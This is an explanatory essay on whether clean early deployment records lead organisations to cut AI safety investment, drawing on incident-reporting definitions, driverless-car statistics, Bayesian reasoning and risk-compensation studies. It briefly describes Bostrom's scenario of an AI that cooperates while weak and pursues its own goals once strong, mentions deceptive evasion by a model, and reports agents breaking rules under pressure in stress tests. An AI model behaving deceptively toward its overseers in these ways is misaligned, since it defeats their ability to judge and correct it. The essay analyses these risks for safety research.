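# Why good early deployment metrics may reduce safety investment in AI systems

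## What the claim says and how it could be true or false

An organisation usually introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system through a pilot or limited release and counts problems such as crashes, complaints, bad answers that reached customers, and times when a human had to take over. These counts are its early deployment metrics. Good metrics encourage the organisation to expand the system's use, as intended. Some researchers worry that they also encourage it to invest less in safety, which would make a later accident more likely.

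The worry is older than today's AI. *CHALLENGER* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988), about the Space Shuttle that broke apart in 1986, argued that repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about the odds of the next success, and that engineers and managers keep fine-tuning the system, lowering those odds, until something fails badly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to AI. Bostrom imagined years in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, until everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. By the time researchers test a far more capable system, the falling accident rate and a history of false alarms both count against anyone who urges caution. Bostrom feared a machine that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own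 goals once it is strong, but the broader claim requires only that people relax too soon.

### A chain of four links

Put step by step, the claim runs like this:

1. A pilot or early release goes on for a while and nobody records a serious harm.
2. The people in charge lower their estimate of the risk.
3. They watch the system less closely or spend less on protection, or they fail to spend more as its use grows.
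4. The chance of serious harm rises.

A clean record is a period of operation in which nobody recorded a serious harm, whether or not any occurred. Vigilance is how closely people watch a system and how likely they are to catch a failure. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that an organisation devotes to preventing or limiting harm, including through security, and the delays it accepts for the same purpose.

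Any step in this causal chain can fail. A firm might lower its estimate of the risk but keep spending on safety because a regulator requires it. Or it might drop a safeguard that never stopped anything, which would leave the chance of harm unchanged. Evidence that one step happens does little to show that the others do.

The clean record is the easiest link to establish and to misdescribe. To judge one, a reader needs to know the exposure behind it (the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, in miles, tasks or patients), the detection rate (the share of harmful events that somebody noticed and recorded), and what the record-keepers were counting. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while California and New York also count some events, such as deceptive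 evasion by a model, that only raise the risk of a catastrophe. The same year could therefore be clean under the EU's definition but not under California's. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that people under-report AI harms so much that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, often don't appear in a record that counts only realised harm. Definitions of a near miss also differ. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains that the definition in NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers only events that were "successfully prevented", and that reporting them is voluntary. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) considers events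 in which chance helped to avert the failure. A near miss is a reason to keep the safeguard that stopped it or, if luck stopped it, to add one. Neither kind is a reason to relax precautions, yet the record shows no harm in either case.

The estimate of risk falls only if somebody's belief changes, which we can check by comparing what people say or do about a danger before and after the quiet period. Dillon and Tinsley hypothesised that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later reported that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and make riskier decisions, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). The effect is not universal. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter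 of South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha missed in 1996 before Hurricane Fran arrived later that year. They looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people dismiss the second warning because the first proved to be a false alarm, and did not find one.

There is more theory than measurement on AI itself. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, coined the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it has earned. The gap grows because satisfactory uses accumulate while severe failures are too rare to correct people's impression of the system. The paper is a perspective piece, and its curve showing the gap is an illustration not based on data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which stress tests combined ambiguous instructions,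 pressure to get a result and the authority to act. The tests produced rule violations that never appeared in an ordinary chatbot setting. The paper infers that people with long experience of compliant behaviour may grow overconfident, which is plausible, but the experiment measured only the agents' behaviour and did not test people's confidence.

Researchers can test fairly directly whether good metrics reduce vigilance, for instance by planting faults and counting how many the supervisors catch. To test whether good metrics reduce safety investment, they would need dated figures for budgets, headcounts or testing times, and ideally a comparison organisation with a worse record, since a budget can shrink for many reasons. AI laboratories publish little of this, and claims about falling safety budgets there rest mostly on inference.

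Two older ideas give some reason to expect the response. One is risk homeostasis, the theory of the psychologist Gerald Wilde. As the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) sets it out, people have a level of risk that they accept, and they adjust their care until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. On this theory a low accident rate makes people less careful, but harm then climbs back only to the accepted level, unless they consistently misjudge the danger. (Hedlund describes a more modest idea, risk compensation, on which people "use up" added safety through riskier actions.)

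The other idea, which applies more to organisations, is the safety paradox, in which success in preventing accidents removes the signals and motives that keep prevention going. This can affect how an organisation responds to a risk even when nobody's estimate of that risk has changed much. For example, a safety team with no accidents to point to may fail to win funding.

To show that a cut in safety investment increased harm, a researcher needs to compare the accident rate per unit of exposure after the cut with an estimate of what the rate would have been without it. An accident that follows a cut may have had another cause, and a fast-improving system may become safer despite a cut. Serious accidents are also rare, so researchers often have to use a proxy such as missed faults.

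*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) describes how safeguards could lead to greater harm even if nobody becomes less careful. A climber with chalk on her hands gets higher before she falls. Similarly, if safeguards prevent early failures while an AI system grows more powerful, the first failure comes when the system can do more damage. The argument rests on the strong assumption that failure is inevitable and safeguards only postpone it.

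### Three responses that look alike

Suppose a hospital has used an AI system for a year without a recorded injury and now halves the number of staff who check its output. An outside observer cannot tell whether this is a mistake.

The cut in checking may be justified learning. The system may really be safer than the hospital feared, and the year may have been long enough, and the checks good enough, to show it. The chance of harm may still rise a little because fewer people are looking. But checking takes money and time that the hospital could use on other patients, so a rise in the chance of harm does not by itself make the decision wrong. The decision-makers made an error only if they also misjudged how large the rise would be.

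Or the hospital may have read too much into a record that proves little, inferring from "we have seen no harm" that "there is no danger". This absence-of-evidence reasoning affects its estimate of risk. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, which is a little too strong. A year without observed harm is some evidence of safety, and how much depends on whether a dangerous system would probably have caused noticeable harm in that time. A system that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of harming none of its first 1,000 patients.

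The remaining possibility is that the hospital wanted to save money or keep up with a rival, and the clean record was a convenient justification. In that case the estimate of risk didn't affect the decision, so correcting it wouldn't lead the hospital to decide differently.

Competition alone can clearly reduce investment in safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five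 chance of ending after each further round.

The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict Unsafe choices either. In a later analysis of data from 338 participants, the best predictor was the rival's last move. Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make Unsafe choices more likely, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These are after-the-fact findings from a game, so they deserve the usual caution. Still, players often chose Unsafe, even under the 90% ceiling, although none of them had a clean record to misread.

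Published accounts describe two AI companies cutting back on safety testing or commitments, but none of the reasons given is a run of uneventful releases. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a *Financial Times* report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 and only days with its later o3. The newspaper's sources blamed the race with Meta, Google and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's own post (2026) lists ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that no company could achieve alone.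 People may leave out reasons they do not notice in themselves, but on the stated reasons neither case supports the claim.

Anthropic's history also contains a counterexample. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards, mainly to keep its model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, under a policy that tied protection to what a model could do. Such a rule applies whether or not anything has gone wrong yet.

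An outsider could try to tell the three responses apart with a test that Barkett and colleagues propose, which uses the successive versions of laboratories' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if an organisation is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting. The test is good at separating learning from the other two responses. It is weaker at separating an organisation that reads too much into its good record from one that merely uses the record as an excuse, because competition can also lead people to accept weaker evidence. Barkett and colleagues describe, for example, how schedule pressure at NASA moved the burden of proof onto those who wanted to stop a launch. Separating these two cases would require asking what the organisation would have done with a bad record, or finding rivals under equal pressure whose records differ.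 Barkett and colleagues have not run their test, and they concede that the public facts fit learning as well as drift.

### Budgets that fall and budgets that stand still

The claim covers organisations that cut their safety investment and also those that fail to raise it. The second case is harder to see because no document records it. If a company spends $1 million a year checking a system that performs one million tasks a year, it spends a dollar a task. If use grows to ten million tasks and the budget stays the same, it spends ten cents a task.

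Whether ten cents is too little depends on the kind of protection. Human review has to grow with use, or reviewers will see a smaller share of the system's work. A fix to the model itself protects every copy at no extra cost. So a flat budget can be enough, and anyone who says otherwise should name the protections that have weakened.

Capability also complicates this, since a more capable system can do new kinds of damage and costs more to test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days with new models instead of weeks, while the tests themselves used more and more computing power. One testing company, EquiStamp, had a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, a laboratory could raise its testing budget every year and still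 know less about each new model than about the last. The testers Axios interviewed attributed these constraints to cost, the race to release, and the fact that laboratories give them access voluntarily, rather than to good safety records.

Organisations usually rely on staged deployment to keep safeguards in line with use. They release a system to more users, or with less supervision, one step at a time, and decide at each step whether to continue. Much depends on whether expansion is the default. Barkett and colleagues object to schemes that expand deployment unless someone proves a failure, because a clean record then allows expansion even if it is weak evidence of safety. They would require positive evidence of safety before each step, and would give the power to halt deployment to people who are not responsible for shipping the product.

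### Laboratories and the firms that adopt their models

Two kinds of organisation make these decisions. Laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models, and banks, hospitals, software companies and others adopt them. Most people encounter AI through these adopters, as Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI told Axios.

The laboratory and the hospital see different data. The laboratory has its own test results and a view of use across many customers, but it may never learn that a patient took the wrong medicine after a doctor read the model's answer. The hospital is far more likely to learn that, but it sees only its own patients, perhaps a few thousand, and may not hear about a failure at another hospital. Each can therefore have a clean record for a reason the other would find unconvincing. A hospital may also rely on the laboratory's record and treat millions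 of harmless conversations as evidence about prescribing, even though most of them have no bearing on it.

AI laboratories and the firms that adopt their systems also bear different losses. An adopter's losses come mainly through its own customers, insurer and regulator. A laboratory can lose its reputation everywhere at once, and in the worst cases much of the damage would fall on people who never bought anything from it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the two as separate players. The laboratory sets an initial level of safety and performance, the adopting firm refines the product, and they split the revenue on terms agreed in advance. In the model, suitable safety standards for both players lead to better safety and performance than standards for only one or for neither. This result is theoretical, but it fits the practical worry that each party will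 rely on the other's precautions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some organisations deploying AI lack effective safety measures for the system as a whole and that audits of organisational safety are uncommon, so such a firm may have a clean record only because nobody was checking for problems.

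## Driverless cars: how much a clean record can prove

Driverless cars are a good case for studying how much a clean record can prove, because their operators count the miles, US rules require them to report any crash with an alleged injury, and human drivers provide a benchmark. A fleet can show fairly quickly that it seldom injures people, but it may need years of driving to show the same for deaths, which are rarer.

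### The rule of three

Imagine a system that performs n tasks without a recorded harm. Assume for now that every task carries the same chance p of a serious harm, that the tasks are independent of one another, and that somebody would have noticed any harm. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

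(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three is that after n independent trials with no event, the event rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hospital whose AI has handled 1,000 patients without harm can rule out, at that level of confidence, a harm rate above 3 in 1,000, but not a rate of 2 in 1,000. The rule works because a system with a rate of 3/n would cause three harms in n tasks on average, and only about one such system in twenty would cause none by luck.

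The 95% is how often the method gives a correct result, not the probability that this particular system is safe. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be dangerous in the first place.

### Why deaths take so many miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

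Most acceptable fleets would also fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has about a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore treated 275 million miles as a minimum and also calculated the distances needed for fleets that do have accidents.

| What the fleet needs to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
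|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, if it has no such event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20%, if the true rate is about this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than this, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The columns differ because precision depends on how many events are observed, and only indirectly on miles driven. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, whether they are injuries or deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet reaches 96 injuries in about a seventieth of the distance.

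Driverless Future objects that the RAND report counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver's reliability. This is fair, but the correction lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the minimum distance to roughly 300 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND model relies on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small counts. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile minimum, which comes from an exact formula, but it matters for very safe fleets. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's bell-curve formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

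That is still a great deal less than 11 billion. The distances look hopeless mainly when a fleet is only slightly better than people.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, formerly Google's driverless-car project, has now driven about as far as the RAND minimum. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares them with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It reports 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 183 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

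Chance could plausibly move the count of 183 events by about 15% either way, which would still leave it far below 1,024. The advantage almost certainly exists, but its size is debatable because the benchmark involves some judgement. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, though the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers.

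The evidence on serious injuries is more limited but still good. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about three crashes against an expected 58. A count of three is imprecise, and the long-run average could be as high as nine, but that is still much less than 58.

Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show how many crashes were fatal. RAND's test requires 275 million miles without a death, so driving 271 million miles does not by itself mean that Waymo has nearly passed it. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human average. With one fatal crash the limit would be about 1.7, and with three it would be about 2.9. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Any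 number of fatal crashes from zero to three is therefore compatible with Waymo being much safer than human drivers or no safer.

(The count has gaps too. Waymo leaves a crash marked as "unknown" in this category if it can't obtain the police report in time, and it excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of US road, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.)

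The injury figures are encouraging, since many of the things that injure people also kill them, but they can't replace the missing figures on deaths. Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. Its reduction in deaths depends on which types of crash kill people and on whether driverless cars have rare failures that human drivers don't, and the 82% figure doesn't establish either.

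### The freeway pause

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, an omission that became important in November 2026. Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company offered freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

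It had done the same in May after similar incidents, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The department said the cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes.

None of this contradicts the 82%. Miles are a convenient measure of exposure, but what matters is how often the cars meet each hazard. Even 271 million miles of mostly ordinary city driving may include very few encounters with a closed freeway lane with a crew working in it. A record from city streets, however long, is therefore little evidence of how the cars would handle that situation.

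A crash count wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the recent incidents were near misses that Waymo says involved no collisions or injuries. The regulator had figures for near misses as well as crashes, and it restricted the service because of the near misses. That is evidence against any simple version of the claim that good metrics make people relax. The restriction also matched the setting in which the evidence was bad, since Waymo's cars stayed on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

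### How much silence is worth

The rule of three gives a limit but ignores prior beliefs. Bayesian reasoning includes them by starting with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusting it according to how well that hypothesis predicted what happened. On this view, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is only half true. Silence from a working smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire, but an alarm with a flat battery would be silent either way, so its silence isn't evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of silence if there is a danger and the chance of silence if there isn't.

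Suppose an organisation thinks its new AI system causes a serious harm in either 1 of every 1,000 tasks or 1 of every 100,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. The system then completes 1,000 tasks, and nobody records a serious harm.

The chance of such a run is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, if the worse hypothesis is true, and 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%, if the better one is. Because the organisation began with equal odds, the new probability of the worse hypothesis is 37 / (37 + 99), or about 27%.

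If the organisation notices only one harm in five, its chance of recording a harm on each task drops to 1 in 5,000 under the worse hypothesis and 1 in 500,000 under the better one, so a clean record becomes likely under both.

| | Worse system (1 in 1,000) | Better system (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the run | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a clean record if every harm is noticed | 37% | 99% |
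| Probability after the run | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of a clean record if a fifth of harms are noticed | 82% | 99.8% |
| Probability after the run | 45% | 55% |

So the same record lowers the probability of the worse system from 50% to 27% with perfect detection, but only to 45% with the poorer detection. To lower it to 5%, the organisation would need about 3,000 clean tasks with perfect detection and about 15,000 with the poorer detection. If the organisation missed every harm that occurred, no number of clean tasks would change the probability.

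Real organisations have more than two hypotheses and can only guess at their detection rate. But the example still shows two things that matter for safety investment.

A justified fall in the estimated risk per task doesn't justify any particular expansion. With perfect detection, the clean run cuts the expected rate of serious harm from about 1 in 2,000 tasks to about 1 in 3,600. If the organisation then increases its use from 1,000 tasks to 10,000, it should expect nearly three serious harms in the next period, compared with about 0.5 when it started. That may be worthwhile if the tasks are valuable enough, but the organisation should make the choice knowingly.

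Cuts to monitoring also make later records look better. Suppose the system is the worse one, and with full monitoring the organisation would record about one harm per 1,000 tasks. If it cuts monitoring until it notices only a fifth of harms, it will record about one per 5,000. An incautious manager could take the drop as proof that the cut was safe, when the record has become weaker evidence of safety. Anyone who uses a clean record to justify less checking therefore needs to estimate the detection rate both before and after the cut.

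Harm from driverless cars is easier to detect than harm from many other AI systems. A collision that hurts someone is hard to miss, and Waymo's cars carry sensors that record it. A wrong medical answer or a subtle software flaw may cause harm months later, in a setting its developer doesn't monitor.

### Changes that weaken the record

The calculations so far assume that the system tested is the same one that will be used later, which is only roughly true for driverless cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Those miles are only partly evidence about a new version. Suppose a fleet covers 250 million miles without a death on old software and 25 million on new software. The 95% upper limit is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million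 miles if the old miles count in full, and 12 if they don't count at all.

The truth usually lies between those limits, because a new version inherits much from the old one and engineers usually make changes to improve the system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, say the old evidence can be kept if the developer shows convincingly that the change did not make the system less safe. Any error in relying on the old record then makes the new version look less safe than it is. They also warn that attempts to remove defects from machine-learning systems may not reduce the failure rate and could just make it go up and down, so a repair needs evidence of its own. Waymo's corrections after May are a small example, since according to the department they did not keep the cars out of construction zones.

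Failures may also be correlated. The rule of three treats every task as independent, but thousands of copies of a model share the same weaknesses and may all encounter the same trigger, such as a faulty update or a trick that spreads among attackers. The three Waymos in one construction closure seem to be an example, although the published account doesn't establish that they failed for the same reason.

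A record provides less evidence when its outcomes are correlated. Suppose a system's 1,000 tasks come in ten batches of 100, and the conditions in each batch decide whether all its tasks fail or none do. The organisation has then observed only ten independent trials. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%, whereas the rule of three applied to all 1,000 tasks would give 0.3%. Few systems are that extreme, and Bishop and colleagues think independence is an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare enough. That seems reasonable for ordinary car trips, but less so for an AI service in which one unusual event can reach every customer in an afternoon and cause many harms at once.

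Finally, a system may behave differently once it has more access. An assistant that only drafts emails can't send a confidential file to the wrong person, so a year of harmless drafting doesn't test for that failure. Bishop and colleagues require future tasks to have the same mix of relevant characteristics as past ones, so data from summer driving, for example, are a poor basis for predictions about winter. Giving an AI system a company's passwords is a bigger change than going from summer to winter, because it adds new kinds of task and raises the damage that one mistake can do.

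An AI system may also respond differently to the new situation. In the extreme case, which worries Bostrom, a machine cooperates only while it is weak. A longer clean record under restrictions would then be no evidence about behaviour without them, since a dangerous machine and a safe one would produce the same record. Even without such a machine, the evidence has to come from conditions close to those of the planned use, which is one reason to extend access in small steps.

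### When past safety justifies expansion

Clean records are still useful evidence. Reliability researchers around Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini have studied for decades how much confidence such records deserve. Strigini (2021) notes that the RAND result was "not news", since he and Littlewood had made a similar argument in 1993 that testing in operation alone can't provide enough confidence when safety requirements are extreme. They concluded that people should combine the record with whatever else they know, including how carefully engineers built and checked the system.

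Knowledge from outside the driving record can greatly change how many miles are needed. Bishop and colleagues cite a Bayesian analysis, drawing on *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), in which the 275 million miles fall to 69 million if there is already 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Such confidence is hard to justify for a car that relies on machine learning, but the analysis shows that two fleets with identical records can deserve different amounts of trust.

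Bishop and colleagues then ask a more modest question than RAND did. To allow another year of operation, a regulator only needs to know that a mishap in that year is unlikely enough, not that the death rate is below one in 100 million miles. If the year goes well, the regulator will have more evidence for the next decision. The researchers call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast it can go.

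The simplest version of the method starts with a probability, say 90%, that the system has no dangerous design fault. The other 10% covers faulty systems, whose failure rate nobody knows, so the method assumes whichever rate would be worst for the decision at hand. That rate is low enough that the system was likely to get through the past period, but high enough that it is likely to fail in the next. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would probably cause no trouble in the period ahead.

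Suppose the organisation wants to operate for five times as long as it has so far. In the worst case, a faulty system has about a 69% chance of having survived the past period and an 84% chance of failing in the coming one. The clean record then reduces the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 7%. Multiplying 7% by 84% gives a 6% chance of a mishap, or 94% confidence that there will be none. Any other assumption about faulty systems would give at least as much confidence.

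The more future operation an organisation wants to be confident about, the surer it must be at the start that the system has no dangerous fault. To have 95% confidence in as much operation again as the system has already completed, it needs to start out 82% sure. For ten times as much, it needs to start out 93% sure. For a hundred times as much, it needs to start out about 95% sure, which means that almost all of the confidence comes from what people believed at the start rather than from the record.

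This confidence covers less time when the fleet grows, because more vehicles get through the same number of vehicle-months sooner. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot of five vehicles that runs for 24 months without a mishap, under assumptions that support 95% confidence for five times as much future operation. That would cover the next ten years if the fleet stayed at five, but only about ten months if ten vehicles joined every month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the margin from falling below about 15 months. Staged deployment of this kind gives a decision-maker a number to check before each step.

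They offer an approximation for cars on public roads, where a complete absence of faults isn't plausible, that holds for a short early period. Suppose a company starts with 80% confidence that its accident rate is below one in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during testing. If one car runs for a month without an accident, the company can run three cars the next month. If it keeps the fleet at nine cars after the third month, its 13 accident-free vehicle-months justify a little over four more months at that size.

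The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made in advance failed. Even a small doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a claimed mishap rate of one in ten million missions. If there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, ten thousand times the claimed figure.

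A clean record is most useful as evidence that a system is not much worse than expected. A system that fails once in a hundred missions has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a mishap, so 300 clean missions would cut Strigini's 10% doubt to about half a percent. An organisation that has run a careful pilot can reasonably worry less about such systems, but those 300 missions would do almost nothing to confirm the claim of one in ten million.

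Bishop and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their method. It assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, which suits a driverless crane in a factory better than a consumer car with frequent updates. A single accident also completely destroys confidence in the system's safety, and even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have one if it grows large enough. They think losing all confidence is the right response early on, when a serious accident within the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong sign that the car is less safe than its makers believed.

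The method supports more operation under the same conditions, not operation with fewer safeguards. Strigini says that safe, surprise-free operation "under strict monitoring" rightly reassures us, but that reassurance depends partly on the monitoring. If a pilot program had a safety driver in every car, its clean record is evidence about the car and driver together, and removing the driver creates a new system. The same is true of withdrawing physicians' review from an AI that prescribes medicines, as a pilot program in Utah does in stages. The Space Shuttle's engineers faced a related problem when they took past flights as evidence about the next one.

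A developer can recover some of the missing evidence by studying the interventions. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each moment when a test driver took over, to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. A pilot with no crashes gives some support for removing the driver if no interventions were necessary, but it is a reason to keep paying the driver if the driver had to step in forty times to prevent crashes.

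## Munich taxis: whether people use up added safety by taking more risk

Even if an organisation is right that a system has become safer, it can lose much of the benefit if people respond by taking more risk with it. Road-safety researchers have studied this response for decades, usually by comparing the number of crashes a safety measure prevented with the number engineers expected it to prevent.

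The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975. According to Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Peltzman analysed American data from 1947 to 1972 and concluded that the vehicle safety rules of the 1960s had not reduced the highway death rate. He thought drivers had traded some of their new protection for "driving intensity", such as speed and thrills, and had shifted some of the danger onto pedestrians. In Peltzman's model, a safer car makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers choose more of it. The model doesn't specify how much more, so risk compensation may offset a small or large part of a safety gain.

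### A feedback loop with a fixed target

Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis makes a much stronger prediction. As the ILO Encyclopaedia presents it, the theory describes a loop:

1. People weigh the costs and benefits of risky behaviour and settle on a level of risk they accept, the target risk.
2. They form an impression of how much risk they currently face, the perceived risk.
3. If the perceived risk is below the target, they behave less carefully, for example by driving faster. If it is above the target, they take more care.
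4. Everyone's behaviour together produces the year's accidents.
5. The accidents change the perceived risk, often after a delay, and people adjust again.

In this theory, only the target level of risk is set outside the feedback loop. Better brakes lower the perceived risk, so people drive less carefully until the perceived risk matches the target again, and accidents per hour of driving return to their old level. Accidents per kilometre may still fall, since people may cover more ground in each hour. The theory implies that only a change in the target can lower the hourly rate permanently. Rewards for accident-free driving might produce such a change.

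The theory therefore predicts full offset, which ordinary risk compensation does not. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the General Motors researcher Leonard Evans, gives a formula that makes the difference easy to see:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

The value of f is 0 if drivers don't react and −1 if they use up the whole gain. With an f of −0.4, brakes that should prevent 10% of crashes would prevent 6%. Wilde's theory requires f to be about −1, at least in the long run, for every measure that doesn't change drivers' target level of risk.

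### The taxi experiment

Anti-lock brakes gave researchers a good opportunity to test this. They keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They performed very well on test tracks, and one analysis of past crashes predicted that they would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany if every car had them.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars of the same make that differed only in whether they had anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because drivers who choose to buy such brakes may already differ from those who don't. German insurers, for instance, found higher crash rates among cars with the brakes, but riskier drivers may have been keener to buy them. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

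According to Vrolix, drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and looked less far ahead than drivers without them. They also braked very hard more often and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The researchers thought that some drivers had become inattentive because they felt safer, and that some overestimated what the brakes could do.

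In his account of the crash records, which Vrolix relays, Wilde stresses that the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often. But the difference was not statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that the brakes made crashes more likely. Evans gives a better reading of the data in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, where he says the same experiment found no overall difference in crash rates but different types of crash in each group.

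Evans also infers that the brakes reduced total harm, because the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. That inference is less secure, because Vrolix reports that in a further year of records from the same company, crash severity did not differ between taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and the taxis with them had more crashes on slippery roads.

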